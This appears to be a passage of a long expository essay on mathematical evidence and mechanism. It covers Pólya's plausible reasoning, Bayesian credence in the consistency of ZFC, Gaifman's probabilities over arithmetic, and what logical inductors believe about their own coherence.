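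Most of these patterns follow from the probability calculus. If A implies B, then "A and B" says no more than A, so

P(A given B) = P(A) / P(B).

Since P(B) is at most 1, verifying B never lowers the credence in A, and the less likely B seemed beforehand, the more A gains. If Euler had given his formula a credence of only 0.1 and thought a wrong formula had one chance in a million of matching the decimals, the match would have raised his credence to 0.99999. For a rival R that cannot be true together with A, the rule is P(A given not R) = P(A) / (1 − P(R)), so a conjecture with credence 0.3 rises to 0.5 when a rival with credence 0.4 is refuted. Analogy has no such simple formula, but one can suppose that an unknown general principle would imply both statements, so that verifying one supports the principle and, through it, the other.

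Pólya used the probability calculus to find whether a credence should rise or fall, but declined to assign numbers. How strongly a result supports a conjecture depends on what else a mathematician knows, much of which she could not write down. Two experts may therefore agree that a result supports a conjecture but disagree about how strongly.

This is a realistic picture of how people work. *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, summarises the procedure as guessing, testing the guess on examples, and then proving it. According to *Is it plausible* (2023), the kind of activity Pólya described takes up most of the time and energy of anyone working towards new mathematics.

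### A small machine that tests set theory

Any theory that proves the consistency of ZFC, the standard set theory, is at least as likely to be inconsistent as ZFC itself. Paseau concludes that direct evidence for the consistency of mathematics as a whole apparently has to be non-deductive. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead defended a disputed axiom on non-deductive grounds in 1910. They wrote that the reason for accepting any axiom is "always largely inductive", because many nearly indubitable statements follow from it and nothing probably false does.

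The consistency of ZFC is equivalent to the claim that a certain small Turing machine never stops. A Turing machine has a finite number of states and a table that specifies, for each state and each symbol on its tape, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A programmer can build one that lists the theorems of ZFC one by one and stops if it reaches a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, this machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does.

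Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson tried to find out how small a machine with this kind of independence could be. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) describes one with 7,910 states. Its link to set theory depends on a combinatorial statement by the logician Harvey Friedman. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Friedman has not published a proof of the result the machine needs. In the same month, Stefan O'Rear produced a 1,919-state machine that, unlike theirs, searches directly for a contradiction in set theory. By August 2025 the record was 432 states, and in October 2026 it fell to 215 with a machine by Vladimir Reshetnikov, who used the AI system Claude to formalise the result in a proof assistant.

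The machines since O'Rear's leave out two axioms, choice and regularity (which excludes, for example, sets that are members of themselves). This simplifies the search without changing the question, because ZFC is consistent if and only if the smaller theory is (XnoobSpeakable and C7X, 2025, *Talk:Logical independence*).

A 215-state machine with two symbols has a table of only 430 entries. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson mentions a similar machine with 4,888 states that stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Pólya's mathematician can look for evidence about Con(ZFC) just as she does about Goldbach's conjecture.

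She would learn almost nothing by running the 215-state machine, though, because it searches blindly and would need far longer than the age of the universe to reach the proofs in an ordinary textbook. Set theorists search more cleverly, by developing the consequences of the axioms where a conflict seems most likely.

### What a failed search is worth

Let C be the claim that ZFC is consistent, and let S be the fact that a century of work on set theory has produced no contradiction. If C is true, S was bound to happen. If C is false, a contradiction exists and everyone has missed it. Call the probability of missing it m. Bayes' rule then gives

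P(C given S) = P(C) / (P(C) + (1 − P(C)) × m).

Suppose that the mathematician starts with a credence of 0.5, and thinks that the search would have missed an existing contradiction with probability 0.2. Her new credence is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. If she puts the probability of missing it at 0.999, she gets 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4995), or about 0.50025, so a hundred years without a contradiction have hardly changed her mind. The calculation for three starting credences looks like this:

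| Credence before the search | m = 0.01 | m = 0.2 | m = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.977 | 0.682 | 0.3002 |
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.833 | 0.5003 |
| 0.7 | 0.996 | 0.921 | 0.7002 |

The strength of the evidence depends on m, which nobody has measured. People who began far apart end up close together when m is small, but stay where they started when it is near 1.

The value of m is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on how long the shortest contradiction would be. Let q be the probability that, if ZFC is inconsistent, its shortest contradiction is short enough for people ever to find. However long they search, m cannot fall below 1 − q. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.5 that ZFC is consistent and puts q at 0.8 can never get above 0.83 just from failed searches for a contradiction. If she puts q at 0.5, the limit is 0.67. People soon found contradictions in Frege's system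 and others, which suggests a high q, but that record leaves out any contradiction too long to find.

The searchers' attitude also matters. *The Landscape of Large Cardinals* (2022) recalls that the set theorist Jack Silver believed measurable cardinals were inconsistent and spent his last two decades at Berkeley trying to derive a contradiction from them. His failure is better evidence for their consistency than the failure of people proving other things to come across a contradiction over the same number of years.

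Bayes' rule is also difficult to use here, because coherent credences, as defined earlier, give 1 to every theorem. If the first n proofs of ZFC contain no contradiction, PA can verify this by a finite calculation, however large n is. A coherent reasoner is therefore certain of it before anyone looks, and she learns nothing when a human search finds no contradiction. Many Bayesians require equal confidence in logically equivalent sentences. Corfield (2001) argues that this assumption "plays havoc" with attempts to understand mathematical reasoning, and he favours a modified Bayesianism. Pólya's mathematician needs some such modification, because she learns from calculations whose results she did not know in advance.

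### Woodin's prediction and the evidence from structure

*The Landscape of Large Cardinals* calls it a misconception that set theorists justify their stronger axioms mainly by the fact that no contradiction has been found. Set theorists also have a picture of what the axioms describe, in which one starts with the simplest sets, forms all sets of those, and repeats the process without end. This picture supports the consistency of ZFC much as our picture of the natural numbers supports that of PA, which is one of Pólya's arguments by analogy. The support is weaker for ZFC because the hierarchy of sets is much more complicated than the series of numbers.

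Unexpected connections between theories also provide evidence of consistency. The axiom of determinacy states that in certain infinite games one of the two players always has a winning strategy. Woodin cardinals are a kind of very large infinite number. Set theory with determinacy in place of the axiom of choice is consistent exactly if ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals is. *The Landscape of Large Cardinals* finds it hard to believe that such an intricate theory, developed largely independently of large cardinals, could exist if it were inconsistent. The theorem doesn't rule out that both theories are inconsistent, but evidence for the consistency of either supports the other, since a contradiction in one would produce a contradiction in the other. The same paper warns against inferring consistency from usefulness, because an inconsistent axiom can be used to prove anything.

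In Vienna, Woodin claimed that nobody would find an inconsistency in ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals in the next 10,000 years, and he offered to resign his position if anyone did. O'Connor reports the offer in *ZFC + Woodin Cardinals Consistent* and proposed the claim to Foresight Exchange, a prediction market. Woodin calls the claim a specific prediction about the physical universe, in a passage that Trimble, Carlson and Kocsis discuss in *Projective Determinacy* (2024). According to *Steel's Programme* (2020), Woodin thinks such predictions hold because the axioms are true. Kocsis doesn't find the argument convincing and jokingly compares it to reading events back into Nostradamus.

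The prediction is much safer than the claim that the theory is consistent. It comes true if the theory has no contradiction, or if it has one that nobody finds in time. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in consistency, who thinks that 10,000 years of searching would miss a contradiction with probability 0.999, should be 99.95 per cent confident of Woodin's prediction. So a person could bet heavily on Woodin's side without having an opinion about whether the theory is consistent. Woodin himself also believes the axioms, which is more than the bet requires.

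*Is set theory indispensable?* (2009) represents the sceptical side. It finds the usual evidence that ZFC is consistent "persuasive but not compelling", and argues that ZFC very likely proves some false statements about numbers. ZFC could do so and still be consistent, but it could not then prove a false Π1 sentence, which is a sentence of the same form as Goldbach's conjecture. The mathematician's credence in Con(ZFC) therefore carries over to the Π1 sentences that ZFC proves, but not to all its theorems about numbers.

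### Baker's objection and two false conjectures

Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to about 4 × 10^18. Baker (2007), in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, argued that such checks give no support to a claim about every number. Gottlob Frege had already observed that position in the number series matters, unlike position in space. The properties of numbers change with their size, and people can examine only small ones. So the sample is always biased toward small numbers, and it is an infinitely small part of the whole.

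Number theorists are nevertheless almost certain of Goldbach's conjecture, and Paseau explains that their evidence goes well beyond the checked cases. In 2013 Harald Helfgott proved a close relative of the conjecture, that every odd number from 7 upwards is the sum of three primes. A rough probabilistic argument also supports the conjecture. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If primes were otherwise scattered at random, an even N would be a sum of two primes in roughly N / (2 (ln N)²) ways, which is about 10^15 at the edge of the checked range. A counterexample would have to have none. Small even numbers are the most likely counterexamples, and checking them has turned up none.

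Baker later gave up his argument. In *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, he still holds that the sample is biased, but he now thinks the bias helps. The first thousand numbers include an unusual variety of squares, primes, Fibonacci numbers and extreme cases, so they test a general claim severely. He compares this to testing a supposed limit on human strength by measuring professional athletes.

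His example of a pure generalisation from instances is one of Pólya's own. In 1919 Pólya counted the prime factors of numbers, with repetitions, and found that for every n from 2 to 1,500, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of them. He conjectured that this holds for every larger n too. Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958, and the first exception is n = 906,150,257.

The Mertens conjecture of 1897 is an even stronger warning. Franz Mertens considered the whole numbers from 1 to n that are not divisible by any square larger than 1. Some have an even number of prime factors and the rest have an odd number. He conjectured that for every n above 1 the two counts differ by less than √n. This is true for every such n up to at least 10^16. But Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that the conjecture eventually fails, and nobody has yet found an n for which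 it does.

In both cases there were theoretical reasons to doubt the conjecture, although the instances checked gave none. Pólya's conjecture implies certain relations among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes, and Baker reports that specialists thought these relations unlikely. If the plus and minus signs in Mertens's sum behaved like coin tosses, the total would eventually exceed √n. The same kind of probabilistic reasoning that supports Goldbach's conjecture is therefore evidence against Mertens's. Confirming instances are much stronger evidence for a conjecture when an independent argument of this sort also supports it.

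This weakens the evidence from failed searches for contradictions in set theory. Small numbers are the hardest test of Goldbach's conjecture, because a counterexample becomes less likely as the numbers grow. We have no similar reason to expect a contradiction in ZFC to have a short proof. Longer proofs are far more numerous, and they can combine the axioms in ways that nobody has tried. Con(ZFC) looks more like the conjecture that no odd number is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors). Paseau cites that conjecture as one whose early cases are easy, since an odd perfect number would have to exceed 10^1500. So the reasons to believe ZFC is consistent have to come mostly from the picture of the hierarchy of sets and its connections with other mathematics.

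### Whether a machine could weigh the evidence

A computer can apply Bayes' rule, but someone has to supply the starting credence and m. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers whether a mechanical procedure could produce such estimates from rough arguments. The procedure would treat quantities as independent until someone pointed out a connection between them, as the estimate for Goldbach's conjecture treats primes.

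For Con(ZFC), this starting assumption conflicts with what mathematicians believe. There are infinitely many proofs, so if each new one has its own chance of completing a contradiction, one should expect a contradiction. Most arbitrary collections of axioms probably are inconsistent. The paper allows that the hierarchy of sets is a concrete reason to treat ZFC differently, because one can build very large sets in ZFC that nearly satisfy all its axioms. The usual argument that some set satisfies all of them assumes an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that its existence already implies Con(ZFC). The paper therefore calls the heuristic status of Con(ZFC) "highly unclear".

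Nobody has written a program that turns the evidence about ZFC into the confidence set theorists actually have, but Gödel's theorem doesn't explain why. For a long time nobody could write a program that recognised faces either, and people could not say how they recognised them. To establish a difference in principle, an anti-mechanist would need to show that no program could weigh mathematical evidence as people do, and a theorem about what formal systems prove does not show that. Pólya's mathematician also doesn't supply a formal system to which the theorem could apply, since her credences rise and fall and she does not add each plausible conjecture to her axioms.

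The anti-mechanist might do better to claim that evidence of this kind amounts to knowledge. Paseau defends the unorthodox view that in the best cases it can, even without a proof. He contrasts these cases with a lottery, where a ticket holder has the same evidence that the ticket will lose whether or not it does. The record of failed searches for a contradiction in ZFC resembles the lottery if a long contradiction would almost certainly have escaped notice, because the record would then look the same whether or not ZFC was consistent. The evidence from structure may be better. If it gives a set theorist knowledge of Con(ZFC), the anti-mechanist still has to explain why a program that used the same evidence in the same way would not have that knowledge too.

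Suppose a set theorist has a credence of 0.99 in Con(ZFC) and the best available program has 0.5. Her higher credence doesn't make her the better judge, because a more gullible person might have 0.999. If she can state her reasons, a programmer can try to include them in the program. If she can't, one could compare her record with the program's on conjectures that mathematicians later settled. Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that either would have the better record.

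## Gaifman's probabilities on the sentences of arithmetic

Pólya's mathematician has credences in a few conjectures and adjusts them as evidence comes in. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, studied probabilities that cover every sentence of a formal language. Applied to arithmetic, they describe an ideal reasoner whose beliefs are coherent, including her beliefs about undecidable sentences. No machine can be that reasoner, and the proof uses Gödel's theorem. An anti-mechanist who has failed to separate minds from machines by what they prove might therefore try to separate them by what they believe.

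### Coherent credences

Write P(s) for the credence in a sentence s. The credences are coherent over PA if they meet two conditions:

1. If PA proves s, then P(s) = 1.
2. If PA proves that s and t are not both true, then P(s or t) = P(s) + P(t).

PA proves "s or not s", so P(not s) = 1 − P(s). Likewise, if PA proves that s implies t, then P(t) is at least P(s).

For example, PA proves that if ZFC is consistent, then so is PA. This leaves three possibilities, and a coherent reasoner might divide her credence among them like this:

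| Possibility | Credence |
|---|---|
| ZFC and PA are both consistent | 0.95 |
| PA is consistent and ZFC is not | 0.04 |
| Neither is consistent | 0.01 |

Her credence is 0.99 in Con(PA) and 0.95 in Con(ZFC). If she became certain of Con(PA), her credence in Con(ZFC) would rise to 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96.

One can split these possibilities further by deciding each sentence of arithmetic in turn. Each infinite series of decisions that never leads to a contradiction gives a complete consistent extension of PA, which contains all of PA's theorems and, for every sentence s, either s or its negation. Gaifman showed that any coherent credences correspond to a probability distribution over these extensions, as Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) explain in *Inductive Coherence*. P(s) is the total probability of the extensions that contain s.

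Some of these extensions are false of the actual numbers. If PA is consistent, some of them contain the sentence that PA is inconsistent, even though PA proves, for each particular number, that the number does not code a proof of a contradiction. The reasoner in the example assigns probability 0.01 to extensions of this kind.

### Gaifman's condition

Gaifman's condition excludes them. It requires that

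P(every number has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(0, 1, …, n all have F).

Suppose someone is about to toss a coin forever and thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Her credence that the first n tosses all land heads is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1/2)^n, which approaches 0.5. Gaifman's condition requires her credence that every toss lands heads to be 0.5. Without this condition, coherence with her credences about finite runs would allow any value from 0 to 0.5.

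The difference matters when she starts to observe the tosses. By the same rule that explained Pólya's first pattern,

P(all heads given n heads) = P(all heads) / P(n heads).

After ten heads this is about 0.999, and it approaches 1 as the heads continue. If she had started with 0.3 for "all heads" and the same credences about finite runs, she could never get above 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Gaifman's condition therefore lets a reasoner approach certainty about a general claim by observing its instances, provided she started with a credence above 0 in the claim.

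There is also a simple reason to accept the condition. If 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only numbers, then "every number has F" is true exactly when all its instances are. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that the condition follows if one considers only interpretations in which every object has a name.

For Con(PA) the effect is more drastic. PA proves every instance, so all the credences on the right-hand side are 1, and the condition makes P(Con(PA)) equal to 1 as well. The reasoner becomes certain of the general claim because she is certain of every instance, not because she has searched for contradictions. Without the condition, her credence could stay at 0.99 forever.

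### Why no program computes coherent credences

Suppose that a program could compute coherent credences over PA to any desired accuracy. A second program could use it to build a complete consistent extension of PA, in a construction that Mercier and colleagues give. It goes through a list of all the sentences of arithmetic, s1, s2, s3 and so on:

1. P(s1) and P(not s1) add up to 1, so at least one of them is above zero. The program computes both more and more accurately until it finds one that is certainly above zero, and chooses that sentence. Call it c1.

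2. P(c1 and s2) and P(c1 and not s2) add up to P(c1), which is above zero. So at least one of these is above zero too, and the program finds one and chooses s2 or its negation accordingly.

3. It continues through the list, always keeping its credence in the conjunction of all its choices above zero.

PA cannot refute any of these conjunctions, since a coherent reasoner gives credence 0 to whatever PA refutes. The choices are therefore consistent with PA, and together they settle every sentence. If we take them all as axioms, a program can check whether a given sentence is an axiom by running the construction until it reaches that sentence. But Rosser proved that every consistent theory that includes PA and has axioms a program can check leaves some sentence undecided, so no program can compute P. Gödel's original theorem is not enough here because it also assumes ω-consistency, which may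 fail if the construction chooses false existence claims.

Asking only for estimates that approach each credence from below would not help. Since P(not s) = 1 − P(s), approaching P(not s) from below means approaching P(s) from above, and a program that did both could compute P(s).

The problem also arises for sentences that PA can decide. Given a program for P, one can write a program D that contains a description of itself and computes P's credence in "D prints 1" to within 0.1. If the result is below 0.5, D prints 1, and otherwise it prints 0. This calculation is finite, so PA proves which number D prints. If D prints 1, coherence requires a credence of 1, but D computed a value below 0.5. If D prints 0, coherence requires a credence of 0, but D computed a value of at least 0.5. A coherent reasoner would need to know the result of every calculation that ends, including D's, which depends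 on what she believes about it.

Programs can still approach coherent credences if they are allowed to keep changing their estimates. Garrabrant and colleagues describe such a process, adapted from one by Abram Demski. It chooses computer programs at random, with shorter ones more likely, and reads their outputs as lists of sentences. It accepts each list that is consistent with PA and with everything accepted so far, and discards the rest. Repeated without end, this almost surely produces a complete consistent extension of PA. The credence in s is the probability that s ends up in this extension. Every undecidable sentence gets a credence strictly between 0 and 1, because it and its negation each have some chance of being accepted first.

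A program cannot always tell that a list is consistent, but it can assume so until it finds a contradiction, and estimates made this way converge to the right credences. Mercier and colleagues use a similar idea of Solomon Feferman's to build converging credences, but they consider such credences useless for finite reasoners because no one knows at any stage how close the estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. In the dispute about mechanism, though, these credences count as something a machine can have, since people also revise their opinions without knowing which ones are final.

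### Certainty about every arithmetical truth

If credences are coherent over PA and meet Gaifman's condition for every property definable in arithmetic, then every sentence of arithmetic has credence 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues prove this by working up from simple sentences to complicated ones.

PA proves every true sentence that a finite calculation can settle, such as "7 is prime", and refutes every false one, so the true ones have credence 1 and the false ones 0. A Π1 sentence says that every number has F, where a program can check F. Its credence is the limit, as n grows, of the credence that 0 to n all have F. If the sentence is true, PA proves this finite claim for every n, so each credence is 1 and the limit is 1. If it is false, the credences are 0 once n reaches a counterexample, so the limit is 0. A claim that some number lacks F is the negation of a Π1 sentence, so its credence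 also equals its truth value.

Logicians call a sentence Π2 if it has the form "for every number n there is a number m such that…", followed by something a program can check. "There are infinitely many twin primes" is an example. Each instance is an existence claim, which already has credence 1 or 0 by the previous step. A finite conjunction of sentences with credence 1 also has credence 1, so the limit is 1 if all the instances are true and 0 if one is false. The same step works for three alternating quantifiers, then four, and so on. This covers every sentence of arithmetic, because each is equivalent to one that consists of alternating quantifiers followed by something a program can check.

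The resulting reasoner is certain of every truth of arithmetic, including the Gödel sentence of every consistent theory. It assigns all its probability to the single extension that contains exactly the truths, rather than spreading it over several extensions.

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, which implies that no program can compute the credences of Gaifman's reasoner or even converge to them. To see why Tarski's theorem holds, suppose that a formula were satisfied by exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. Gödel's device for self-reference would then produce a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own number does not satisfy the formula, and this sentence would be true if and only if it was not true. If a program did converge to the reasoner's credences, the condition "from some stage on, the program's estimate for s stays above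 one half" would define truth in arithmetic, contradicting the theorem.

The forum post *Non-axiomatic math reasoning with naive Bayes* overlooks this obstacle. It proposes a system that gathers ever stronger evidence for statements about the whole numbers, and claims that Gödel's limitation doesn't apply because the system never produces proofs. The post admits that no computable function could estimate how long the system would take to converge on the truth. But Tarski's theorem implies that no single program converges to the truth about every sentence of arithmetic, however slowly, whether or not it produces proofs.

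Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, give every truth of arithmetic credence 1 as a convenience. They add symbols for observable facts, such as how a coin lands on its nth toss, and study credences about those facts, using arithmetic as a background for stating hypotheses. They know that the whole credence function cannot be defined in arithmetic, so they call it definable if the part concerning simple observational sentences is. Certainty about arithmetic may be a sensible idealisation for studying coin tosses, but in a debate about whether anyone can know the truth of Gödel sentences, it assumes the answer.

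### Credences that converge and what they miss

A designer might require only that the machine's estimates converge to coherent credences and that, in the limit, it be certain of every true Π1 sentence, without having to know the truth about more complicated ones. The machine would then become certain of the consistency of every consistent theory. No machine can meet even this weaker requirement.

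Suppose that a program produces a series of estimates for every sentence, and that these converge to coherent credences P. For each sentence s there is then a first stage N such that no later estimate differs by more than 0.1 from the estimate at N. Call the estimate at N the settled estimate for s. P(s) lies within 0.1 of it. With Gödel's device one can construct a sentence R such that

PA proves: R if and only if the settled estimate for R is below 0.5.

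Let N be the first such stage for R, and let K be the sentence "after stage N, the estimate for R never differs by more than 0.1 from the estimate at N". K is true by the choice of N, and it is Π1 because a program can check it stage by stage. A finite calculation shows that no earlier stage has this property, so PA together with K proves what the settled estimate for R is.

If it is below 0.5, then PA derives R from K, and coherence requires that P(K) is at most P(R). But P(R) is less than 0.6. If the settled estimate is 0.5 or more, then PA derives the negation of R from K, so P(K) is at most 1 − P(R), which is at most 0.6. In both cases

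P(K) ≤ 0.6,

although K is true. With a margin smaller than 0.1, the same argument gives a bound as close to 0.5 as one likes.

A machine can still be certain that PA is consistent, because its designer can add Con(PA) to its axioms. The designer can also add many other true Π1 sentences by any rule that a program can follow, but some other true Π1 sentence will then have a limiting credence of at most 0.6. Lucas said much the same about an engineer who adds Gödel sentences to a machine's axioms.

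Another option is to insist on certainty about the true Π1 sentences and relax coherence. Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied this in July 2013 after a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), they showed that if a reasoner's credence in true Π1 sentences converges towards 1 as it sees more and more instances, and the reasoner has certain plausible coherence properties, then some short true Π2 sentences get arbitrarily low credences in the limit.

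A self-referential sentence shows how something like this can happen. Assume that a program's credence in each true Π1 sentence approaches 1, and that if PA derives a sentence t from a true Π1 sentence, the credence in t approaches 1 and the credence in its negation approaches 0. Other credences need not settle. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "the program's credence in S is below 0.01 at infinitely many stages". If S were false, the credence in S would stay at 0.01 or above from some stage on. The statement that it does so from that stage on would be a true Π1 sentence, and PA derives the negation of S from it. The credence in S would then have to approach 0, which is a contradiction. So S is a true Π2 sentence, and the program's credence in it is below 0.01 at infinitely many stages, even if it sometimes rises again.

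### What a reasoner can give up

Putnam had wanted an inductive logic that was rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and could also serve as the design for a learning machine. According to Mercier and colleagues, Gaifman credited him with first noticing that the richer the language, the harder the probabilities are to compute. In arithmetic, incompleteness returns as a choice between computability, coherence and learning general claims from their instances:

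| Reasoner | Can a program do it? | Coherent over PA? | Certain of every true Π1 sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaifman's condition for every property | No, not even in the limit | Yes | Yes |
| The process that samples random programs | In the limit | In the limit | No |
| A machine that believes each Π1 sentence until it finds a counterexample | Yes | No | In the limit |

Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, give up computability. They prove that there are probabilities that agree with deductive logic, allow learning by Bayes' rule and can confirm general hypotheses. They also want the probabilities not to be dogmatic, because a hypothesis that starts at credence 0 stays there whatever the evidence.

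One way to combine these aims is to list the sentences that are true in at least one interpretation where every object has a name, choose such an interpretation for each sentence, and give the interpretations weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The credence in a sentence is the total weight of the chosen interpretations in which it is true. Every sentence on the list starts with a credence above 0, and Gaifman's condition holds because every object has a name. But no program can produce the list if the language includes arithmetic. Hutter and colleagues offer their theory as an ideal and briefly consider how a reasoning agent might approximate it.

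The quality of an approximation depends on how it behaves before the limit. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a program could give arbitrary credences to a claim about a long calculation, switch to 1 or 0 when the calculation ends, and still be coherent in the limit. They therefore require the program to recognize patterns early. For example, if a fast method can list a series of theorems, the program's credence in the nth theorem at stage n must approach 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are far too long to find by then. The credences of an algorithm called a logical inductor are also computable and become coherent only in the limit, but they must meet the further condition that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit them.

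Gaifman dropped the requirement of full coherence in a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources. He considers a reasoner who works with a limited stock of arithmetical sentences and can do only a limited amount of deduction. Her credences have to be coherent only as far as that deduction reaches. If she has worked out that s implies t, she should not give t a lower credence than s, but she is not at fault for ignoring an implication whose proof she could not have found.

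Suppose she wonders whether a certain 100-digit number is prime. About one in 230 numbers near 10^100 is prime, so with no other information she might start with a credence of 1/230. Noticing that the number is odd doubles her credence to 1/115. Finding that it is not divisible by 3 raises it to about 1/77, and ruling out 5 raises it to about 1/61. A coherent reasoner would have given the sentence probability 1 or 0 from the beginning and could have learned nothing from these checks.

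Someone who has calculated further can therefore win money from the limited reasoner by betting that the number is composite when she doesn't yet know its factors. She may also need to revise her credences whenever she draws a new inference. Neither is a reason to think her irrational, because she could avoid both only by knowing the outcome of every calculation in advance. A program can easily represent credences on a finite set of sentences, so the theorems about coherence are no obstacle to it. But neither those theorems nor Gaifman's limits on deduction provide any guidance about which credences it should start with.

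### Whether people escape the trade-off

People are not coherent over PA. Most have never heard of most of its theorems, and a mathematician who wonders whether a 100-digit number is prime has a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in a sentence that PA either proves or refutes. The theorems about what no machine can do therefore don't separate actual people from machines, because people don't do it either.

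An anti-mechanist may reply that she means people as they would be with unlimited time and no lapses of attention. Turing's machines are idealised too, so the request is fair. It gives her a new argument, which is valid:

1. The credences of an idealised mathematician converge to coherent credences over PA.
2. In the limit she is certain of every true Π1 sentence.
3. No program's credences do both.
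4. So no program has the credences of an idealised mathematician.

The second step is the problem, since the third is a theorem and the first is a reasonable idealisation. The second assumes that for every polynomial equation without whole-number solutions, the mathematician would eventually become certain that there are none. She would also become certain of the consistency of every consistent theory, even one whose axioms were an arbitrary jumble a million pages long that corresponded to nothing she understood. The good evidence mathematicians have for Goldbach's conjecture doesn't show that evidence exists for every true sentence of the same form. Gödel saw in 1951 that the question was open. He concluded that either the mind surpasses every machine or some problems about polynomial equations are absolutely unsolvable. He favoured the first alternative but did not claim that his theorems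 proved it.

The anti-mechanist could instead follow Lucas and try to beat one program at a time. In the original argument, the logician can write down a machine's Gödel sentence as soon as she has its description. The sentence K is harder to find because it mentions the stage N after which the estimates for R stay close together, and nobody can read N off the program's description or recognise it from a finite part of the run. Even someone who knows that the program converges knows only that one of infinitely many candidates for K is right. If she guesses a stage and the estimates have stayed close for a billion steps, she has evidence that they will stay close, but another program with a record of the run would have the same evidence.

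She can write down the sentence S, since it does not mention a stage. But to conclude that S is true, she must know that the program's credence in every true Π1 sentence approaches 1 and that the program draws the required consequences. PA can prove that if the program has these properties, then S is true, so the program may well come to believe this conditional too. Putnam raised the same objection about consistency. She has an advantage only if she can establish something about the program that it has no good reason to believe about itself.

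People may also satisfy the second premise in some way that nobody has yet described, and the mechanist cannot rule this out with Gödel's theorem or Gaifman's probabilities. But Lucas set out to prove that minds are not machines, so his side has to give a reason for believing the premise. People visibly do something closer to what Gaifman's 2004 paper describes. They hold credences in a limited number of sentences, make those credences agree as far as they have worked out the connections between the sentences, and change them when a calculation counts against them.

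## What a logical inductor believes about its own credences

Lucas maintained that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency, whereas no consistent theory that includes PA can prove its own. A machine with credences might at least be confident of its own consistency, but that could mean the consistency of the theory it learns from, the coherence of its credences, or the reliability of its future credences.

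*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs a logical inductor, an algorithm in which one program lists the theorems of PA day after day while another assigns new credences every day. Each credence is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking a limited sum. The inductor's credence in any sentence that is undecidable in PA, such as Con(PA), converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

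### Coherence in the limit

On any given day the inductor's credences are incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works for two particular sentences. On day 17 it might have credence 0.01 in one sentence and 0.12 in the conjunction of both, so its credence in the other sentence given the first would be 1,200 per cent. Some incoherence is unavoidable because a program computes each day's credences, and no program can compute credences that are coherent over PA. A simpler reason applies to this algorithm, which lists credences for only finitely many sentences each day and gives every other sentence, including infinitely many theorems, credence 0.

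The credences converge over time. If the credence in some sentence kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could forever buy shares in it at 40 cents and sell them at 60. The limits are also coherent. If the credences in a sentence and its negation settled at 0.5 and 0.4, a trader could keep buying both shares for 90 cents, and one of them must pay $1.

This reasoning assumes that PA is consistent. An inconsistent PA would prove both a sentence and its negation, and coherent credences would have to give 1 to each, which is impossible. Any credences would also satisfy the definition of a logical inductor, because no trader could make unlimited profits from them. A trader's profits count only if they occur under some assignment of truth values that fits the theorems listed so far, and no assignment would fit once the list contained a contradiction.

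So the inductor's confidence in its own coherence depends on its credence in Con(PA). This is an inference from the theorems, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not draw it themselves. Let L be the arithmetical sentence "the inductor's credences converge to coherent credences over PA". PA proves that L implies Con(PA), since there are no coherent credences over an inconsistent theory. Therefore

limiting credence in L ≤ limiting credence in Con(PA) < 1.

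PA can probably also prove that Con(PA) implies L. If so, the two limits are equal, and an inductor that settles on 0.7 for Con(PA) also settles on 0.7 for its own eventual coherence.

The inductor becomes almost certain that its current credences are incoherent. For every n, PA proves that the credences of day n are incoherent, because a finite calculation produces the list of that day's credences and finds a theorem missing from it. A program can quickly write down these sentences about incoherence one after another, and for any such series of theorems, the inductor's credence in the nth on day n approaches 1. The inductor's credences keep improving even though it is nearly certain, every day, that that day's credences are incoherent, whereas Lucas thought that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all.

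### Knowledge of today's credences

The inductor also learns what its current credences are. The introspection theorem applies to a series of sentences s1, s2, s3 and so on, one for each day, of which a program can write down the nth in time polynomial in n. It also needs bounds a_n and b_n, which an efficient rule calculates from the credences up to day n, and efficiently computable margins d_n that shrink towards 0. There are then errors e_n, also shrinking towards 0, such that on every day n:

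- if the credence in s_n lies between a_n + d_n and b_n − d_n, then the credence in "my credence in s_n today lies between a_n and b_n" is above 1 − e_n;
- if the credence in s_n is not between a_n − d_n and b_n + d_n, then the credence in that statement is below e_n.

For example, let s_n be the sentence that the 10^n-th digit of π is a 7. If no fast method predicts these digits, the inductor's credence in s_n on day n approaches 0.1, and it becomes nearly certain that this credence lies between 0.05 and 0.15.

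The theorem doesn't bound the error on any particular day, so it guarantees nothing about a single sentence on a single day. It also guarantees nothing when the credence lies within the margin around one of the bounds. No proof could completely remove this second limitation, because some sentences refer to their own credence.

### A sentence about its own credence today

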